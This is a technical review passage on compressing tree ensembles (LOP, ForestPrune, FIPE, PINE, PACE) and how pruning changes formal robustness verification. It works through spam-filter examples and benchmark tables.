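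One fit sets all the numbers for a level. Devos, Oruç and colleagues, in *Tree Ensemble Compression for Interpretability*, a set of slides on an earlier version, describe it as logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Let n range over the nodes at the current depth, counting a branch that ends earlier as a node of its own. Let 1ₙ(x) be 1 if input x passes through node n and 0 otherwise, and let fₙ(x) be the score of the leaf that x reaches below n, or 0 if x does not pass through n. The ensemble's total score is then

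F(x) = Σₙ (cₙ fₙ(x) + bₙ 1ₙ(x)),

and LOP chooses the numbers that minimise

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σₙ (|cₙ| + |bₙ|).

The first sum is the logistic loss over the training examples. The second is the L1 penalty, which here measures the size of the coefficients, not the size of an attack. The slides do not state whether the penalty includes the biases, but their example ends with some leaves at exactly 0, which suggests it does.

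An L1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly 0, because reducing a coefficient from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.1 to 1. With a penalty on squares, reducing a small coefficient to 0 lowers the penalty very little, so coefficients become small but rarely reach 0.

After each fit, LOP multiplies the coefficients into the leaves, adds the biases and moves down one level. Because a single fit covers all the trees, the remaining leaves can compensate for what it removes. A larger λ removes more, up to a limit on how much accuracy may fall on validation data. In the 2025 experiments, this limit was 0.5 percentage points.

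Pruning trees with an L1 penalty predates LOP. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) describes a method that gives every node in the forest a weight, fits all the weights at once, and then deletes any test whose descendants all have a weight of 0. For 100 full trees of depth 8, this method fits 51,100 weights at once. LOP first fits 101 numbers for the same ensemble, and its later fits cover only the parts that remain.

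### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter adds up the scores of three trees, and a positive total means spam:

| Tree | First test | Score if true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 10 links | −1 | second test: at most 8 capitalised words gives 0.6, more gives 1 |
| B | at most 12 links | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | at most 8 capitalised words | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose also that no training message has exactly 11 or 12 links. The tests at 10 and 12 then split the training messages the same way, so the filter hardly needs both.

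At the root level, the fit might give the coefficients 1.5, 0 and 1, with a bias of 0. The zero coefficient removes tree B, and the leaves of A change to −1.5, 0.9 and 1.5 to compensate.

At the next level, the fit might give A's remaining subtree a coefficient of 0 and a bias of 1.2, which turns the subtree into a single leaf. This loses the difference of 0.6 between its two old leaves. To compensate, the fit doubles the scores in C to −0.6 and 0.6. The ensemble now has four leaves instead of seven, and its total scores have changed as follows:

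| Links | Capitalised words | Original | After the root level | After the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | at most 8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| at most 10 | more than 8 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 11 or 12 | at most 8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 11 or 12 | more than 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| at least 13 | at most 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| at least 13 | more than 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Every training message keeps its predicted class, but a message with 11 links and few capitalised words was previously classified as legitimate and is now classified as spam. If the validation data contain no such messages either, the accuracy check cannot detect the change.

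### ForestPrune and the other baselines

*ForestPrune* (Liu and Mazumder, 2022), the closest alternative to LOP, chooses a depth for each tree and cuts off everything below it. This can remove many nodes because their number grows exponentially with depth. For example, a full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, and cutting it to depth 7 leaves 127. The algorithm typically takes seconds on ensembles of a few hundred trees and datasets with tens of thousands of rows. However, to keep one useful deep branch, it must keep every other branch of that tree to the same depth, whereas LOP can cut each branch separately.

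Devos and colleagues compared LOP with ForestPrune and three other methods on 14 binary classification datasets. They trained several ensembles on each dataset with XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, varying the depth, the number of trees and the learning rate. Their conference slides give these averages:

| Method | What it does | Compression | Loss in percentage points | LOP's compression relative to it |
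|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRL1 | Removes whole trees and refits the leaves | 1.5× | 0 | 33× |
| Individual contributions | Selects a subset of the trees | 5.1× | 0.4 | 9.8× |
| Global refinement | Repeatedly merges leaves with similar scores | 7.9× | 0.1 | 6.3× |
| ForestPrune | Removes layers | 33.4× | 0.4 | 1.5× |
| LOP | Removes trees and subtrees and refits the leaves | 50× | 0.6 | – |

LOP's average loss of 0.6 points exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because the limit applies to validation data and the table shows results on test data.

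Comparing LRL1 with LOP shows the importance of being able to prune inside a tree. Both methods combine an L1 penalty with new leaf values, but LRL1, described in *Joint leaf refinement and ensemble pruning through L1* (2023), can only keep or drop whole trees.

The paper's abstract states that LOP's compression factors are often 10 to 100 times better than those of other methods. The averages support this for LRL1 and roughly for individual contributions, but not for ForestPrune, where the ratio is only 1.5. But averages can hide larger differences on individual models. If LOP compresses two models 10-fold and 90-fold, and another method compresses them 1-fold and 66-fold, the averages are 50 and 33.5, yet LOP is ten times better on the first model. The abstract also covers random forests and regression, which the slides leave out. Still, a user choosing between LOP and ForestPrune for a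 boosted classifier should not expect a tenfold difference.

An independent benchmark suggests that LOP's advantage depends on how small the model has to be. Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, compressed random forests of 250 trees and boosted ensembles of 100 trees on 18 datasets, 10 for regression and 8 for classification. They recorded the best performance each method achieved within 10 KB and within 100 KB. At 10 KB, the forests had shrunk roughly 1,000-fold and the boosted ensembles roughly 100-fold. Counting the datasets on which each method did better, to two decimals, gives:

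| Original model | Size limit | LOP better | Equal | ForestPrune better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 KB | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Random forest | 100 KB | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Boosted | 10 KB | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Boosted | 100 KB | 3 | 4 | 11 |

ForestPrune's wins include the few cases where LOP produced no model within the size or time limit. Raising the size limit often did not make LOP's models more accurate. On a breast cancer dataset, for example, its compressed forest had an accuracy of 0.92 under both limits, compared with 0.96 for the original forest. LOP may have pruned so heavily at every setting that it never produced a larger model.

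At 10 KB, accuracy often fell by far more than half a percentage point. On Spambase, an email dataset, it fell from 0.95 for the original forest to 0.92 with LOP and 0.87 with ForestPrune.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports compression of the same order as LOP's, with boosted regression models shrinking more than 100-fold and only small losses in accuracy. The models went from around 100,000 nodes each (500 trees of depth 7) to a few hundred rules.

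These results suggest that much of an ensemble's size goes toward the last bit of accuracy, as Devos and colleagues also conclude in their slides on the earlier version. They tried not to start from needlessly large models, which would have been easy to compress. From a grid of 160 settings, they kept up to 20 that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other setting did better on one of their criteria without doing worse on another.

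### What compression does to verification time

The abstract and slides for LOP report model sizes and accuracy losses but no verification times, so the speed-up in verification is inferred from model size. An early version of the software is titled *D4.1 Framework for Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2024), but the package only compresses the model, and a separate verifier has to provide the guarantees.

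The inference is reasonable because experiments, including those in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found that verification time rises steeply with the number and depth of trees. But those experiments compared ensembles trained at different sizes, and a pruned ensemble may have a different structure from one that was trained small.

How much a 50-fold compression speeds up verification depends on whether the attacker could reach the removed leaves. As in the earlier example of 100 trees, the speed-up can be enormous or close to zero.

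Both the search and its result can change in the small spam filter. Consider two messages with 5 capitalised words each, one legitimate with 10 links and one spam with 13, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of 1:

| Message | Version | Combinations of reachable leaves | Worst score | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, 10 links | Original | 2 | −0.2 | yes |
| Legitimate, 10 links | Pruned | 2 | 0.6 | no |
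| Spam, 13 links | Original | 2 | −0.2 | no |
| Spam, 13 links | Pruned | 1 | 0.6 | yes |

Pruning removed three of the seven leaves. This halved the number of combinations the verifier must check for the spam message but did not change the number for the legitimate message.

The reported size after pruning depends on which leaves are counted. The slides on the earlier version of LOP give both the number of remaining leaves and the number with a nonzero score, which are 5 and 3 in their example. A leaf with a score of 0 adds nothing to the total, but moving an input into it from a neighbouring leaf still changes the total, so a verifier has to consider all five leaves.

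Removing trees can also reduce verification work by less than a simple exponential formula predicts. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani counted the distinct cases that their verifier VoTE had to examine in vehicle collision models. The number grew exponentially as they added trees, but each new tree increased it by a smaller factor than the last. Removing a few trees from a large ensemble may therefore reduce the work by a smaller factor than removing the same number from a small one.

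The smallest model is not always the easiest to verify. In Vu and Watson's benchmark, their own method, SCATE, had the best average rank at both size limits. SCATE replaces the ensemble with a small neural network, and they acknowledge that this loses the trees' suitability for formal verification. Methods such as CARVE-GBM and Veritas no longer apply, because they rely on the boxes that leaves define.

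### Why robustness can rise or fall

The legitimate message in the example loses its robustness because pruning merged two small steps into one large one. In the original filter, going from 10 to 11 links raises the score by 1.6, and going from 12 to 13 raises it by another 1. In the pruned filter, going from 10 to 11 raises it by 2.7, so the attacker can now get the whole increase by adding one link.

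The same thing can happen in a large ensemble. Trees that look redundant on the training data often have slightly different thresholds, so the ensemble's score changes gradually with a feature's value. If pruning removes most of these trees and raises the scores in the rest, the ensemble's score changes more abruptly.

The spam message becomes robust for a similar reason. It was one link away from the threshold of 12 links, which pruning removed. The nearest remaining link threshold is 10, which the attacker can't reach.

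LOP's objective does not favour either outcome, because it uses only the original training examples, not versions an attacker might have changed. The limit on accuracy loss offers little protection against a loss of robustness, since two of the MNIST ensembles described earlier had nearly the same accuracy but very different robustness.

A user can check the pruned model's robustness directly and use the result to choose λ. In a comparison with the original model, counting the original's timeouts as failures can make pruning appear to raise robustness when it only made verification faster.

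The proofs apply to the pruned model, so that is the model the user has to deploy.

### Reusing thresholds or keeping them apart

Some methods save memory without removing leaves. *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (2025) changes the training of boosted trees to favor features and thresholds that the ensemble already uses. It stores each distinct threshold once in a shared table, and each test refers to an entry in that table. Together with a compact encoding of the trees, these changes reduced memory use 4- to 16-fold compared with LightGBM models of the same performance.

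For example, storing a separate 32-bit threshold for each of 1,000 tests takes 32,000 bits. If the tests use only 16 distinct thresholds, a table of those thresholds takes 512 bits and each test needs a 4-bit reference to it. The total is 4,512 bits, about a seventh as much. Compact storage alone does not make verification easier, because the ensemble still has the same tests and leaves.

Large-spread training requires different trees to use different thresholds for the same feature, because the spread is zero if two trees share one. A large-spread ensemble can reuse a threshold only within a single tree, so it would gain little from a shared table. A model trained to reuse thresholds across trees is unsuitable for CARVE and CARVE-GBM.

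Reusing thresholds might still help a general verifier, because tests with the same feature and threshold always have the same outcome. In the earlier example, 20 trees with 40 different thresholds on one feature allowed up to 41 combinations of leaves. If every tree used the same two thresholds, there would be at most three. This advantage shrinks when the trees use many features. No one appears to have measured how quickly models that reuse thresholds can be verified.

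LOP, by contrast, is compatible with large-spread training. It deletes tests and changes leaf scores but never adds or moves a threshold, so it cannot reduce the spread, and CARVE-GBM remains exact for a large-spread boosted ensemble after pruning. If pruning removes one of the two closest thresholds, the spread may increase, which would allow exact checks for larger budgets. A majority-vote forest would need CARVE-GBM instead of CARVE after pruning, since LOP replaces the votes with scores.

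## Pruning that keeps predictions unchanged

LOP limits how much accuracy an ensemble may lose, but it can change the prediction for an individual input. Functionally identical pruning removes trees only if the predicted class stays the same on every possible input. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm for this, FIPE (Functionally Identical Pruning of Ensembles), which removes whole trees and gives the remaining ones new weights.

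In 2020, Vidal and colleagues showed how to turn an ensemble into one "born-again" tree that predicts the same class as the ensemble for every input. A single tree is easy to verify because one traversal is enough. However, Emine and colleagues point out that this tree takes a lot of computation to build and can be exponentially large.

### The optimisation problem

Let gₘ(x, c) be the score that tree m gives to class c on input x, and let αₘ be the tree's original weight. The ensemble predicts H(x; α), the class with the highest weighted total. FIPE looks for new weights w that solve this problem:

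minimise ‖w‖₀

subject to w ≥ 0 and H(x; w) = H(x; α) for every input x.

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, which is the number of trees that remain. The problem is NP-hard. Given a 3-SAT formula, one can build an ensemble that predicts "false" everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution. The best pruning of that ensemble would show whether it always predicts "false", and therefore whether the formula has a solution.

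All inputs that reach the same leaves get the same prediction, so the number of different cases is finite, but it is far too large to list. FIPE instead works with a small set of inputs that it extends as needed:

1. Start with any finite set of inputs, such as the training data.
2. Find the smallest set of trees, with suitable weights, that matches the original on these inputs.
3. Search the whole input space for an input on which the two models predict different classes.
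4. If there is one, add it to the set and go back to step 2. If the search proves that there is none, stop.

The loop always ends, because each new input reaches a combination of leaves that was not yet in the set.

In step 2, FIPE requires for every input xᵢ in the set, with original class cᵢ, and for every other class c that

Σₘ wₘ (gₘ(xᵢ, cᵢ) − gₘ(xᵢ, c)) ≥ 1.

The 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a prediction. Finding the fewest trees requires an integer program. A faster version minimises the sum of the weights, which is an L1 objective like LOP's. It may keep more trees than necessary, but it preserves every prediction.

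In step 3, FIPE takes each pair of classes y and c and looks for the input that maximises

Σₘ wₘ (gₘ(x, c) − gₘ(x, y)),

among the inputs that the original ensemble assigns to y. If the maximum is positive, the pruned ensemble prefers c to y on that input, so the models disagree.

As published, this test can miss an exact tie. If the pruned ensemble gives y and c equal totals, the maximum is 0 and the search reports no disagreement, but the tie-breaking rule might still pick c. A user who needs a strict guarantee should count such ties as disagreements.

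### A worked example

The three-tree spam filter that LOP pruned also illustrates FIPE. Tree A tests links and then capitalised words, tree B tests only links, and tree C tests only capitalised words. A positive total means spam. No training message has exactly 11 or 12 links.

A alone predicts the same classes as the full filter on the training messages, so FIPE might first keep only A, with a weight of 2. The search then finds a message with 11 links and 5 capitalised words, which the full filter passes but A flags.

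With this message in the set, A alone no longer works, but B alone does. The next search finds a message with 11 links and 12 capitalised words, which the full filter flags but B does not.

Now no single tree matches, but A and B together match with weights 5 and 8. The third search finds no disagreement, so FIPE removes C and stops.

| Links | Capitalised words | Original | 2 × A | 2 × B | 5 × A + 8 × B |
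|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | at most 8 | −1.8 | −2 | −1 | −9 |
| at most 10 | more than 8 | −1.2 | −2 | −1 | −9 |
| 11 or 12 | at most 8 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 11 or 12 | more than 8 | 0.8 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| at least 13 | at most 8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 7 |
| at least 13 | more than 8 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The new weights are necessary because, with their original weights of 1, A and B would give the first message a total of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and flag it.

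### How much FIPE prunes

Emine and colleagues tested FIPE on 11 classification datasets. With the faster version, the average share of trees that remained depended mainly on tree depth:

| Ensemble | Depth | 50 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| XGBoost | 3 | 77% | 72% | 64% |
| Random forest | 1 | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| Random forest | 3 | 77% | 68% | 59% |

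The most extreme results were for ensembles of 1,000 stumps trained with AdaBoost, an early boosting method. Pruning left 79 stumps on average, but only 13 on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, and 18 on a credit dataset from FICO. These two datasets have 12 and 17 features, all binary. A stump on a binary feature has only one useful threshold, so most of the 1,000 stumps were probably repeats of each other.

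Three older pruning methods, when told to keep as many trees as FIPE, matched the original's prediction on at most 88% of test inputs.

Pruning 1,000 stumps took 10 minutes on COMPAS and 7.5 hours on a dataset of house prices. On the same house-price dataset, FIPE ran for 12.6 hours on 100 XGBoost trees of depth 3 and removed almost none of them.

The exact version found smaller ensembles when the trees were deeper, but it was slower still. For 50 XGBoost trees of depth 3 on Spambase, it left 34 trees after 15 hours, while the faster version left 45 after 2.3 hours.

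FIPE works best on stumps, which already have fast exact verification methods under L∞ and L0, so there it can help mainly with L1 and L2. Pruning is more needed for verifying deeper ensembles, but FIPE removes fewer of their trees and takes longer to run.

### Which model a certificate covers

Robustness depends only on the classes that a model predicts around an input. If two models predict the same class everywhere, a proof of robustness or a successful attack on one also holds for the other, under any norm and any perturbation size. A user can therefore keep the original ensemble in service, perhaps because a regulator has approved it, and use the pruned one only for verification.

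In the spam example, LOP reversed the robustness results for two messages. Both messages keep the results they had in the original filter when trees A and B have their new weights. After lossy pruning, a proof applies only to the pruned model.

The argument also applies to any other property that depends only on predicted classes, such as whether a rejected applicant can make a change that reverses the decision, but not to properties of the score. In the original filter, a message with 11 links and many capitalised words and one with 13 links and few capitalised words both score 0.8. After pruning, they score 1 and 7. A limit on how far an attacker can move the pruned model's score therefore does not limit how far the attacker can move the original's. Results about the pruned model's predicted probabilities, rankings or classes at any cut-off other than the one used for pruning do not apply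 to the original either.

In real ensembles, the weights can change drastically. In one ensemble of 200 stumps for the FICO data, FIPE raised the weight of the 180th stump from about 30 to about 1,300.

Like LOP, FIPE keeps a large-spread ensemble large-spread, though a majority-vote forest would then need CARVE-GBM.

### Paying for verification in advance

The search for disagreements is a hard verification problem, which Emine and colleagues describe as a variation on the search for adversarial examples. It is harder than an ordinary robustness query in one respect, because it covers the whole input space rather than the neighbourhood of one input. It also has to include the full original ensemble, and FIPE repeats the search in every round.

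The user has to prune only once, because a functionally identical ensemble works for every later query, whereas each of VeriGB's simplified copies serves a single query. If pruning takes an hour and saves two seconds per query, the user recovers that hour after 1,800 queries. But for an ensemble far too complex for ordinary robustness queries, the search for disagreements may never finish.

### PINE: the same predictions on realistic inputs

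Some of the disagreements FIPE has to avoid are on inputs that could never occur. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) gives examples from two datasets. In the census dataset Adult, one input was a person with only a preschool education but 13.5 years of schooling, who had never married but was listed as a wife. In COMPAS, another input had both no prior offences and more than three.

PINE runs the same loop as FIPE but searches for disagreements only among plausible inputs. To measure plausibility, it divides each numerical feature into four ranges and fits a Chow–Liu tree, a probability model in which each feature depends directly on at most one other. An input's score s(x) is the negative logarithm of its probability under this model, so unusual combinations of values get high scores.

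PINE sets the cut-off for plausibility using split conformal prediction. The user picks a number α and sets aside n inputs that played no part in fitting either model. PINE sorts the scores of these inputs in ascending order and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 inputs and α = 0.1, for example, this is the 90th smallest score.

A future input from the same population as the inputs set aside has a score within the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α. The pruned and original models agree on every input within the cut-off, so they agree on such a future input with at least that probability. This probability is an average over the population, so agreement can be less likely for some groups of inputs. The guarantee also requires the solver to finish every search, because a search that runs out of time without finding a disagreement doesn't show that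 none exists.

Yajima and Matsui pruned boosted ensembles of 30 trees of depth 2 on 12 datasets, with these average results:

| Method | Guaranteed agreement | Measured agreement | Trees removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPE | every input | 100% | 35% |
| PINE, α = 0.05 | at least 95% | 99.96% | 45% |
| PINE, α = 0.2 | at least 80% | 99.6% | 55% |
| PINE, α = 0.8 | at least 20% | 99.15% | 68% |

The measured agreement is far higher than the guarantee, especially in the last row. But it has only been observed on test data, and for α = 0.8 the proof covers only about a fifth of typical inputs.

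Another held-out sample can provide a stronger guarantee for typical inputs. Yajima and Matsui used one to choose the largest α for which they could be 95% confident that the models agreed on at least 95% of the population. This removed 57% of trees on average, and the measured agreement was 99.7%. On one dataset, no α met the standard, so they kept the original ensemble.

Deeper trees remain a problem for PINE. With 30 trees and α = 0.8, it removed an average of 67% of the trees at depth 2 but only 34% at depth 5, while its average running time rose from 4 seconds to almost 16 minutes. At depth 5, PINE removed practically nothing on 6 of the 12 datasets.

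### Why an attacker can get around PINE's guarantee

Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random from the population, and may well choose unusual ones, so the probability of at least 1 − α does not apply to those inputs. Yajima and Matsui list as one of PINE's drawbacks that it has no guarantee under distribution shift, meaning a change in the population of inputs.

In the spam example, suppose PINE treats messages with 11 or 12 links as implausible because the training data have none. It can then stop after the first round and keep only tree A. A verifier would prove that A is robust for the spam message with 13 links and 5 capitalised words, under an L∞ budget of 1. But the original filter is not robust, because removing one link gets the message through. The proof is about A, so it is valid if A has replaced the original filter but dangerously misleading if the original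 is still in service.

A proof for the pruned model rules out every plausible attack on the original, and it rules out all attacks if every input within the attacker's reach is plausible. Under L∞, this condition should be quick to check, because the Chow–Liu score is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. A program could work through the Chow–Liu tree from its leaves to its root to find the least plausible input the attacker can reach. Yajima and Matsui do not propose or test such a check.

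Ignoring logically impossible inputs is harmless if the system rejects inconsistent data, because an attacker then cannot submit them. But an attacker can exploit the gap left by ignoring inputs that are merely rare.

### PACE: adding new trees before pruning

FIPE and PINE can only reuse trees already in the ensemble. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) first generates new trees and then prunes the old and new ones together.

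PACE first finds the matching weights with the smallest sum, which also shows how much each input's constraint contributes to that sum. It then trains a new tree with a focus on the inputs whose constraints contribute most, and adds the tree if it allows a smaller sum. PACE repeats this until no new tree helps, then looks for the smallest matching set of trees in the enlarged ensemble. It searches for disagreements throughout as FIPE does, so the new trees do not weaken the guarantee.

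The user can choose how much of the input space the guarantee covers. The setting δ excludes implausible inputs, and η excludes inputs on which the original ensemble's winning class leads by η or less. With both set to 0, PACE preserves the predicted class everywhere.

Excluding narrow leads is risky when there are attackers, since a small change that flips a prediction often produces only a narrow lead for the wrong class. Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0, and a verifier proves that the pruned model is robust on an input. An attacker may still be able to flip the original model's prediction, but only to a class that leads by at most 0.1.

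The settings strongly affect the pruned forest's size. For a forest of 100 trees of depth 2 on the FICO data, raising η from 0 to 0.1 reduced the number of remaining trees from 58 to 3. With both settings at 0, generating new trees made almost no difference on FICO but halved the number of remaining trees on COMPAS.

With both settings at 0.1, PACE left 2 to 6 trees out of 100 across 11 datasets. Pruning without new trees was sometimes nearly as good and usually much faster. On radar data, with a forest of 75 trees, that method left 9 trees after 9 seconds, while PACE left 3 after almost an hour.

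Akkerman and colleagues also compared PACE with the exact version of FIPE when both had to preserve every prediction. For ensembles of 50 stumps, PACE left fewer trees than FIPE on 6 of 11 datasets for random forests and on 8 of 11 for AdaBoost, and tied on the rest. On four datasets, it replaced all 50 AdaBoost stumps with a single tree.

The number of trees is a poor measure of size in this comparison. On the electricity-price dataset, one of the four, FIPE needed at least 18 stumps to reproduce the original. A single stump could not do this, so if PACE's one tree agrees completely with the original, it must contain several tests. Akkerman and colleagues do not report the number of leaves, though they suggest counting nodes or leaves in future work.

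PACE's faster search for disagreements may be more useful than its new trees. FIPE searches for the input with the largest disagreement, but PACE accepts any disagreement and uses a constraint solver that handles logical rules directly. Even in the random forest setting with the smallest speedup, PACE's search was up to 37 times as fast as FIPE's. For forests of 200 trees of depth 5 or 7, PACE's search finished within 20 hours on 10 of the 11 datasets, while both methods finished on only 5.

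New trees can also have thresholds close to those in other trees, so PACE, unlike FIPE, may turn a large-spread ensemble into one that CARVE-GBM cannot check.

Akkerman and colleagues mention robustness verification as a reason to make ensembles smaller, but neither they nor the papers on FIPE and PINE report verification times. It is therefore unknown how many robustness queries a user must run before any of these methods saves time overall.
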